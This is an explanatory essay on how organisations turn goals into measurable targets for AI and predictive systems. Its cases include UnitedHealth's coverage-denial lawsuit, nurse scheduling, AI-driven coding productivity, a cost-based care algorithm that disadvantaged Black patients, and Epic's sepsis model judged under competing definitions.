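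On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. They include internal records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The latest filings, from August 2026, concern a new defence that UnitedHealth wants to add. By then, almost three years after the suit began, the plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to let them represent other patients in a class action.

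### Nurses' schedules

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with Susan, a nurse working a night shift she had asked not to work. All week she has looked for someone on staff who could override the AI scheduling system, and found nobody. Susan is a fictional composite whose story illustrates the problems nurses complain about but doesn't show how common they are. Wells and Park wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, an advocacy group critical of the AI industry, and drew on focus groups with nurses as well as industry and news sources.

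A hospital could fairly reply that somebody has to work nights, that every schedule disappoints someone, and that software may share out the bad shifts more evenly than a supervisor with favourites. This is a good defence of the goal of having enough nurses on every shift, but it does little to justify a system that nobody on the ward can override. The software may record six nurses on a shift when the supervisor knows that two are new and one has just worked three nights in a row. The schedule also helps determine whether a nurse is free to answer a sepsis alert.

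Wells and Park argue that hospitals should judge these tools by more than technical benchmarks. They also report that little is known about whether the tools save hospitals money. If a hospital buys scheduling software to save money and never checks whether it does, the hospital has a purpose for the software but no success criterion.

Nurses' unions want a say in what an AI system is for. A leader of the California Nurses Association demanded, in a statement quoted by 404 Media, that workers and unions be "empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed".

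### Doubling programmers' output

Software companies are a good place to compare a goal with its measure because they log so much of their work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes the change part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

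The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, which is evidence against the suspicion, prompted by Goodhart's law, that engineers split their work into smaller pieces. The engineers responded little to the email itself. Their output rose when each of them started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09, and can't narrow the range because much of the increase reached all developers at once.

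The measure did not capture a change in how carefully people checked the code. Colleagues normally read a pull request before anyone merges it. As the number of pull requests grew, the load on each reviewer doubled, and the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work.

Even so, the share of changes that engineers later reverted did not rise, which is decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. But engineers revert a change only when they notice a problem and decide that undoing the change is better than patching it. The figure doesn't capture code that works today but that nobody understands well enough to modify next year.

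Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined later stages of the process, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI tools raised the number of commits, which are saved batches of changes, by up to 180%. Pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project, rose by about 150%, but releases, the versions that go out to users, rose by only 30%. The gap is slightly exaggerated because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for the most autonomous tools, which can't release software themselves. Without those tools, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

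The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review, test and launch the software, so extra code piles up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human work at these later stages. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without matching human work, and a high one would mean that code can easily replace that work. At 0.25, even unlimited code would raise final output only up to a limit.

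| Measure | What it captures | Result | What it misses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | Code that developers have written and saved | Up 180% | Whether anyone accepts the code | Demirer and colleagues |
| Pull requests | Changes that developers propose | Doubled per developer | How closely people checked them, and what they are worth | He and colleagues |
| Reverts | Accepted changes that someone later undid | No rise in their share | Problems that are slow to appear or that engineers patch | He and colleagues |
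| Releases | Finished versions | Up 30% | Whether anyone uses them | Demirer and colleagues |
| Use of new apps | Ratings or downloads in the first three months | No rise | Slow starters, and software that firms use internally | Demirer and colleagues |

Demirer and colleagues' data doesn't cover most internal business software, so it can't show how much of the company's extra code reached its customers. But it suggests that an executive who counts pull requests could see output double without customers getting nearly twice as much.

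### Are managers entitled to set the goal?

Managers and ministers have a strong claim to decide what a system is for. Somebody has to weigh the interests of pupils in 2020 against those of pupils in 2019 and 2021, and a teacher who wants the best for one class is badly placed to do that. Williamson was an elected politician who answered to Parliament, and executives answer to the owners who pay for the engineers' time. An insurer that paid for every day of care anybody requested would have to charge its customers more. Nurses and programmers have no better claim to settle these questions, although they may have useful things to say about them.

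Being entitled to set a goal doesn't make someone good at choosing a measure of it. Wanting a grade to mean the same as it did the year before is legitimate. Ofqual chose one way to pursue that, tying each school to its own past results, over a method that would have relied more on teachers' grades. Most doctors would agree that patients should leave a nursing home when they no longer need its care. The target that STAT reported would be a bad measure of this, because it would count a slow recovery as an error. Merged pull requests are a better measure of useful software, but counting them didn't reveal the decline in human review.

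The people doing the work are often the first to know what a measure leaves out. A teacher knows that this year's best physics student is far better than any the school has had before. A physiotherapist can see that a patient can't yet climb her own stairs, and a code reviewer knows that he now approves code without reading it. Before adopting a measure, a manager can ask these people which cases it would get wrong and still keep the right to set the goal.

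That would not have been enough to save the A-level model. Teachers' grades were so far above those of 2019 that any method of keeping the distribution steady would have lowered a great many of them. The goal was part of the problem, and Williamson could not have known in March how many grades it would lower, because teachers didn't submit them until June. He should have been asked then, before any pupil had lost a university place, whether he would accept about 90,000 fewer As than teachers had given, and he would have been entitled to say yes.

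The argument from accountability also works only if people can see the goal. The government published Williamson's letter and Ofqual published its formula, so pupils could work out what had happened to them and whom to blame, and the policy lasted four days. In the nH Predict case, the public learned of the alleged targets from journalists, and the plaintiffs needed a court order to get internal documents. Patients can't object to a target they have never heard of, so an executive who keeps a target secret can hardly defend it by saying he is accountable for it.

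## Choosing a measurable target

Once a manager or minister has said what a system is for, somebody has to turn that aim into a target variable for the model to predict. Data scientists usually choose the variable because they know what data exist and what a model can predict from them. Their choice can determine who gets help, but the people who set the aim may never learn that there was a choice.

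### From an aim to a column of data

Suppose a health system wants to give extra help to the patients who need it most. Getting from there to a trained model takes five steps:

1. Name the decision. The model will help choose which patients get a place in a programme with its own nurses and extra appointments.
2. Say what would ideally settle it. Places should go to the patients who would benefit most.
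3. Find something a model could predict. Nobody can look up how much a patient would benefit from a programme she hasn't joined, so the designers assume that the sickest patients would benefit most and set out to predict need.
4. Find a record of it. No database has a column called "future health need", but it may have diagnoses, blood tests, hospital stays and bills.
5. Fix the details, such as which patients to include, which bills count and over what period.

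Engineers can then train the model and test its predictions against the records. But if they chose bills, these tests measure how well the model predicts bills, and a high score is no evidence that bills are a good proxy for need. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, such errors persist because people habitually treat accuracy as a match between predictions and recorded values. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list the mismatch between the target and what people care about among the recurring flaws of systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future.

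Data scientists have a strong claim to the last two steps. A doctor might propose predicting "a crisis that a nurse's visit would have prevented". That would be an excellent target, but no hospital records it.

### A car-loan company changes its target

Passi and Barocas (2019) give the earlier detailed account of how people make this choice, in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them spent six months working as a data scientist at a large American company and followed a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these details to car dealers as "leads". The project manager wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

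CarCorp staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether a particular dealer would likely be able to finance the person. The data scientists then found that few dealers had told CarCorp whom they approved, which left too little data to train a model. The teams turned to credit scores, which CarCorp had for about a tenth of its leads. Business analysts supplied a rule of thumb that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the teams redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500.

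Each change was sensible, but together they altered who would get a chance. Under the original plan, CarCorp could have sent someone with a score of 480 to a dealer who had lent to similar people. Under the new one, dealers might never see that person's details. But the original plan would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, and Passi and Barocas don't think either target was clearly fairer. They report that nobody on the project explicitly debated the ethics of the choice. It depended much more on what data the company had and what more data would cost.

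Near the cut-off, the models did little better than chance, and the company halted the project. Afterwards, a business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another, and was no longer talking about what makes a good lead.

Business staff took part in the decisions throughout, but the data scientists judged what was feasible, and that judgement ruled out the first target. The people looking for loans had no say in the choice.

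### What data scientists weigh

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had constructed target variables. The interviewees were trying to satisfy five criteria:

- Validity: does the target capture what matters?
- Predictability: can a model predict it accurately from the available data?
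- Simplicity: can colleagues understand it and keep the system running?
- Portability: would it work in another school, clinic or region?
- Resources: what would it cost to collect the data and maintain the system?

The data scientists were often more flexible about validity than about predictability. One decided whether to continue a project using a fixed cut-off of 0.7 on a common measure of predictive performance, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Validity has no single number like this, so a team can lower its standard for validity without noticing. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams set a minimum for each criterion before they start.

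When a target falls short, data scientists can borrow one from an earlier project, combine several quantities, swap one outcome for another, adjust a definition, or replace an expensive measure with a cheaper one.

A researcher predicting complications of diabetes started with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney disease. The new target was partly circular because the model's inputs included blood markers closely related to those used to define kidney disease. The researcher accepted this in a demonstration of a new method but would have worried more about it in a clinic. The switch would also have mattered to a patient whose main danger was a heart attack.

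Another data scientist combined school grades and test scores into a measure of "academic work ethic". Students scored lower on it if their grades fell below what their test scores predicted. The measure matched later records of who stayed at college and graduated, which is some evidence that it captured something real. But a student who works every evening to support her family may also get lower grades than her test scores suggest, and she could fairly object to being described as having a weaker work ethic.

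Guerdan and colleagues don't want to replace this improvising with rigid planning, because improvising can also produce good solutions that nobody would have thought of in advance. One interviewee, a data scientist working on an online maths platform, wanted to know whether rewriting the lessons had helped pupils who struggled to read. The obvious measure was a reading test, but only a small fraction of schools could supply scores. The data scientist didn't want to ask for more testing because it would take time from a crowded school year.

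A colleague's work suggested that pupils' performance on an early lesson in the software was a good proxy for reading ability. The team trained a model to predict test scores from how pupils worked through that lesson, and checked its predictions against the scores they had. They then used the model to identify weak readers at the other schools, and found that the rewritten lessons had helped those pupils a good deal. The data scientist said the team would have used test scores if they had had unlimited data. The workaround was probably better for the pupils, who didn't have to sit another test. The data scientist also thought it was good enough only because little was at stake, and would have been stricter about a model for university admissions.

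The data scientist was the one who judged this a success. The interviewees were also mostly experienced people from the researchers' professional networks, and the study did not include the teachers and clinicians who worked with the interviewees.

Colleagues from another field can help a great deal in choosing a measurable target. One data scientist needed a rule for finding pets with particular diseases in veterinary records, but couldn't recognize the diseases without a vet's help. Vets could recognize a diabetic dog from its notes, but couldn't say from scratch which entries indicated diabetes. So the data scientist wrote a rule, a vet read the notes on animals it had misclassified, and they revised it together, 20 to 30 times.

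Another interviewee dropped a project that seemed to be going well. A model predicted the results of coeliac disease tests with good accuracy, but only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had been tested, and the clinic planned to use the model on everybody. The accuracy figures did not reveal this problem. The data scientist found it by thinking about how patients had got into the records.

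### Cost in place of need

Future healthcare cost does well on most of the five criteria. Insurers already record it, anyone can understand it, and models predict it fairly well. It also seems valid, since sick people generally cost more than healthy ones. Health systems across the United States used a commercial algorithm with this target to choose patients for "high-risk care management", the kind of programme described in the five steps above. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year.

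Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied the algorithm's use at a large academic hospital. They linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to their bills and health records from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

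The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The reason was that the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All these patients had insurance, but poverty can still make it hard to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to research on discrimination by doctors and on Black patients' lower trust in the health system. Black patients had lower costs from surgery and specialists and higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis,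 as one would expect if many of them got care late.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for a white patient and $2,400 for a Black patient, and that the programme takes anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000. A white patient with four conditions has a predicted cost of $12,000 and gets in, but a Black patient with four conditions has a predicted cost of $9,600 and would have to develop a fifth to qualify. Both predictions are exactly right, so making the model more accurate would not help the Black patient.

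### What a different target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated the size of the problem with a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real system would have to predict, so a new algorithm might not achieve the same change.

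They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target variable | Share of all patients' total costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
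| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. This group accounted for less of the total cost but almost as much of the avoidable cost. A hospital could therefore have reached sicker patients and still targeted nearly as much of the spending that the programme might prevent.

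The manufacturer had a reason to choose cost, because these programmes are partly meant to save money. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on services such as primary care and help at home. So even a hospital that cared only about its budget had reason to prefer avoidable cost, which would also have raised the share of Black patients.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and chance could easily explain the difference. If the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, 26.9% would have been Black.

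### After the study

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. According to the study's closing pages, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to build an improved version into a future release, but the 84% comes from an experiment and doesn't measure a change in who received care.

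New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019, the day *Science* published the study. Government Technology, a news outlet, identified the algorithm as the company's Impact Pro. The regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. They called the results unlawful in New York whether or not anyone had intended them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. In July 2024, the financial regulator adopted guidance on insurers' use of AI, but it covers underwriting and pricing (Gaul and Potesky, 2024, *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*), not choosing patients for extra care.

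Some of the researchers later looked for the same mistake elsewhere. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) draws on their work with dozens of organizations, including hospitals, insurers and regulators. They found that bias came from choosing the wrong target far more often than from training on unrepresentative patients. For example, a clinic may want to predict which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but its records of missed appointments also include patients who had no way to get there.

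Using a professional's judgement as the target doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The playbook also describes algorithms that learn to grade knee arthritis from radiologists' readings of X-rays. Radiologists miss some causes of knee pain that affect underserved patients, so an algorithm that matched them perfectly would miss those causes too.

### Who could have caught the error

The manufacturer's engineers knew that the algorithm predicted cost. Health researchers had known for at least two decades that spending on Black patients was lower at the same level of need. Many doctors must have had patients who put off treatment, and those patients knew why.

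But the people who knew about the delays may not have known about the target. In an illustrative case in the playbook, the head of a hospital team says its algorithm predicts "risk", and only the developer's promotional materials show that this means next year's costs. A doctor with the same impression could take a sick patient's low score for an ordinary mistake. Most patients didn't know that an algorithm was scoring them.

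*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* treats the case as a possible failure of knowledge among data scientists, compliance staff and clinicians. Better training might have helped, but much of the necessary knowledge already existed among people who had no reason to meet. Apparently nobody was responsible for asking them.

Even a good meeting would have produced only a suspicion. Confirming it meant comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score, and the hospital had the scores, health records and race data to do that. The manufacturer also had enough data to confirm the result once the researchers contacted it, so it could probably have found the problem first. Instead, the correction came from independent researchers with access to a hospital's data. Such access is rare because most large-scale algorithms are proprietary, so a hospital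 shouldn't count on outsiders to check its software.

### Questions to ask before training

The playbook advises organizations to write down the ideal target next to the actual one. For the care-management algorithm, these would have been "health needs that extra help could improve" and "total medical spending over the next year". Seeing the two together might have made someone uneasy about the actual target, and a few more questions would have turned that unease into a testable concern.

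A recorded value depends on the steps that come before it. A medical bill, for example, exists only if a patient notices a problem, gets an appointment and travels to it, and a doctor then orders treatment. Patients and front-line staff can say where this process breaks down and for whom, while a data scientist looking at the finished column sees only a low number.

It also helps to ask whether two people with the same need could have different values on the target measure. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a similar question about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A purchaser could easily tick "yes" for cost, because cost rises with illness. The question works better when it names groups, such as Black and white patients or people with and without a car.

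The team can then check whether people with the same score are equally ill by some measure other than the target. Obermeyer and colleagues used chronic conditions, blood pressure and blood tests, among other measures. These are flawed too, because a patient who never sees a doctor doesn't get a diagnosis or a blood test. Using several measures is therefore safer.

The comparison has to be between groups. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes a more general test of whether a proposed target predicts other related outcomes. Cost would probably have passed this test, because the model trained on total cost was also reasonably good at finding patients with avoidable costs and chronic conditions.

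Finally, the data scientists can train models on two or three plausible targets and show everyone involved the list of patients each model would select, marking who would gain or lose a place. A nurse or patient doesn't need to understand the models to see that one list contains sicker people. The person responsible for the programme can then choose between the lists and explain the choice.

The playbook team followed part of this approach at a hospital that was worried about its emergency triage. The existing index relied partly on how many resources a patient was likely to use, which can depend on race and insurance. The team asked emergency doctors and experienced nurses to list the serious conditions they would not want to miss. Physicians and data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes they could find in the records. By this measure, the index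 was much better at catching critical conditions in white patients than in Black patients.

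## Defining the condition to be detected

Asking doctors and nurses which conditions they don't want to miss works only if they agree on who has each condition. They agree on the general idea of sepsis but not always on which patients have it, so the same software can look excellent or mediocre depending on whose definition the tester uses.

### A condition without a test

No test can confirm that a patient has sepsis, according to the *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance* from the CDC, the US public health agency. A doctor has to judge whether the patient has an infection and whether the body's response to it is harming the organs. *Sepsis Definitions* (Kalantari, Mallemat and Weingart, 2017) contrasts sepsis with a heart attack, which has a precise mechanism. Sepsis can start from many different microbes in many parts of the body, and the body's response depends on the patient's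 age, sex and other illnesses.

They describe a 55-year-old man who comes to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain, a fever and a fast pulse. His blood pressure is normal, but he has a urinary infection and a high level of lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Under the rules of the federal agency that runs Medicare, he has septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, and the hospital must give him just over four litres of fluid or risk losing payment. Under the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2012 guidelines, he has severe sepsis, one step less serious. Under Sepsis-3, a definition from 2016, he doesn't have sepsis at all.

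Kalantari and colleagues were arguing against the Medicare rule, so they had reason to pick a patient who makes the definitions seem to differ as much as possible. Most doctors would also treat him much the same way whatever they called his illness, with antibiotics, fluids and a hospital bed. But someone testing a sepsis alert has to mark each alert right or wrong, and an alert for this man would be right under two of the definitions and wrong under the third.

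### Version 1 and the billing codes

Epic, whose software 56% of American hospitals and health systems use, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. To train it, the company needed a record of which past patients had developed sepsis and when. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as having had sepsis if hospitals had billed them for it, and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

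Billing codes miss many patients with severe sepsis. For *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* (2025), Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues had physicians review 10,334 patient records from ten German hospitals. The researchers estimated that hospitals had given the correct code to only 30.7% of these patients. Doctors had written the word "sepsis" in the records of about half of them, and where they hadn't, the code appeared only 5.5% of the time. Patients with the code were also sicker, averaging 4.0 failing organs compared with 2.6 for those without it.

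American hospitals bill differently, so the German percentages may not apply to them. But if the pattern is similar, a model trained on billing codes learns mostly from patients whose sepsis was obvious enough for a doctor to name, and those are the patients for whom a nurse least needs an alert.

Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score, and the hospital later bills for sepsis, so the model appears to have predicted sepsis. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan doctor and researcher, told Stat News that the model was "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2021).

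Singh and his colleagues published the best-known test of version 1 in June 2021. They used 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and a definition of sepsis close to those of Medicare and the CDC. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to ContagionLive's *Evaluation of sepsis prediction tool raises questions about proprietary tools*. At the hospital's alert threshold, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

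Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. In a statement reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said they had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. Raising the threshold also couldn't have improved the AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

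Epic had a better argument, which was that the model was meant to find patients who are hard to recognize. It said that in real use the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. If that is the model's purpose, those 183 patients matter more than the total number of cases it caught. But the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations, or about 38 hospitalizations for each of those patients, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

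Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its calculations. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he said.

### When sepsis begins

The timing mattered a great deal. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested version 1 on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations. They kept the model and the definition of sepsis the same and changed only how late in a patient's stay a score could still count as a prediction.

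| Scores that counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Scores before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

A "sign of treatment" was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one such order before the patient met the formal definition. So even a score produced before the patient met that definition often came after a clinician had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that information about the answer gets into the data the model uses to predict it.

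Part of the fall occurs because a model has less data early in a patient's stay. To estimate how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders as inputs. When they excluded scores after the first sign of treatment, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Prediction is evidently hard for any model at that stage, but Epic's seems to have depended more on what doctors were doing.

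An engineer could correctly report an AUROC of 0.87 for software that is useless to a nurse, because the figure includes alerts about patients already receiving treatment.

### Version 2 and the clinicians' definition

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version replaced Epic's own outcome definition with Sepsis-3. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), an Epic spokesperson said that doctors from leading health care organizations had helped the company choose Sepsis-3, and that it did not exist when Epic developed the first model.

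A task force of 19 specialists in clinical trials, epidemiology and the biology of sepsis wrote *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (2016). Older definitions relied on signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse. The task force replaced these signs with the SOFA score, which grades how badly a patient's organs are failing.

To find Sepsis-3 cases in hospital records, somebody has to turn the definition into a database query. The researchers behind *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* looked for two things:

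- Suspected infection: a clinician ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid, and the patient received at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before the order and 24 hours after it.
- Organ dysfunction: the patient's SOFA score rose by at least two points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

Under the profession's definition, identifying a case no longer depends on the billing department, but it still depends on a doctor suspecting an infection. If everyone misses a patient's sepsis and nobody orders a culture or antibiotics, she counts as a patient without sepsis, and an alert that correctly identified her counts as a false alarm.

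The study covered hospital stays and emergency visits in four American health systems. Version 2 produced the alerts while version 1 ran in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. Version 2 had a higher AUROC in all four systems, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

Version 2's better results may not be due to the clinicians' definition, because Epic changed several other things at the same time. Version 1 was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, whereas version 2 combines many small decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns. Epic also revised the predictors, and each health system trained version 2 further on its own past patients. The researchers judged both versions by Sepsis-3, which only version 2 was trained to predict. To isolate the effect of the definition, someone would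 have to train the same type of model on the same patients twice, changing only the definition, and have doctors check the results against full patient records.

Local training probably doesn't explain everything either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested version 2 without local training at three Boston-area hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.86, within the range for the four health systems. That figure used one score per hospitalization. When the researchers instead checked at regular intervals whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62.

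Their version of Sepsis-3 also differed in that it identified organ dysfunction with "quick SOFA", a shorter checklist covering mental state, blood pressure and breathing rate. A hospital that writes "Sepsis-3" into a contract therefore leaves part of the definition to whoever writes the database query, who may be an analyst with no clinical training.

Epic recommended ignoring version 2's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count was available, because early scores varied too much. The four-system study therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught only about 42% of the total (0.60 × 0.699). Excluding them is reasonable in a test of early warnings, since there was hardly time to give one,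 but a manager who reads "60% of sepsis cases" might assume that the figure includes them.

### One model and three definitions

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) provides much cleaner evidence of how the definition affects measured success. The team trained version 2 on patients from Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, using the Sepsis-3 definition. They then ran it there without showing its scores to clinicians, and judged the scores from 198,494 encounters by three established definitions.

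Clinical researchers usually use Sepsis-3. Medicare's reporting on hospital quality is based on SEP-1, which still uses the older signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, designed to track sepsis across the population, requires organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | Median warning |
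|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 1.4 hours |

The AUPRC summarizes how often alerts are correct across alert thresholds. The model did best under SEP-1 by AUROC, but under Sepsis-3 by AUPRC. A salesperson could quote 0.94 and a critic 0.11 for the same scores on the same patients.

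Much of the disagreement comes from how many patients each definition counts as having sepsis. Suppose an alert flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of everyone else. If 29 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, it produces about 23 correct alerts and 194 false ones, so 11% of its alerts are correct. If a stricter definition counts only 12 of the 1,000, about 10 alerts are correct and 198 are false, which is 5%. The AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on how common the condition is.

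The model had a lower AUPRC for the Adult Sepsis Event than for SEP-1, even though the Adult Sepsis Event counted more patients, so the number of cases alone can't explain the difference. The model was worse at distinguishing Adult Sepsis Event patients from the rest. SEP-1 cases may have been easier to detect because the model's input data include signs used in that definition, such as temperature and pulse.

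The definitions also set the onset of sepsis at different times. Half of the patients with an Adult Sepsis Event had reached its defined onset within 1.7 hours of arriving, compared with 5.8 hours for SEP-1. A later onset gives a model longer to issue a warning that counts as early. If a hospital's success criterion were "at least three hours' warning for half of the patients we flag", the model would pass under Sepsis-3 and SEP-1 but fail under the Adult Sepsis Event.

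### Before a doctor suspects sepsis

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test on which version 1 had done badly. Under Sepsis-3, version 2 did no worse when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

Doctors often order a lactate test because they already suspect sepsis. At Michigan, a lactate test was the first sign of treatment in 47% of sepsis cases. Once doctors are worried, they order more tests and watch the patient more closely, so the model has more data than it had before the lactate order, when the patient may not yet have looked very ill.

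In the same test, however, the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, most likely because sepsis was more common among the patients who remained in the comparison. If these were mainly people who later had a lactate test, the model had to distinguish patients with sepsis from others who had also worried a doctor, which is harder than distinguishing them from patients with a broken wrist. Some of the fall in AUROC may therefore reflect a harder comparison. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not significantly worsen before clinicians recognized sepsis, a conclusion that fits the results for cultures and antibiotics better than the result for lactate.

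For a hospital deciding whether to buy the alert, the 0.75 matters more than the 0.89, because an alert helps most when it comes before a doctor suspects sepsis.

The four-system study was more encouraging. When its researchers counted only scores from before the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Among the patients the model caught, the median warning before clinicians acted was 7.1 hours at Michigan and 1.4 hours at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. But Emory had the higher AUROC, 0.90 compared with Michigan's 0.82. A buyer comparing the two by AUROC would prefer Emory's results, even though staff there got much less warning.

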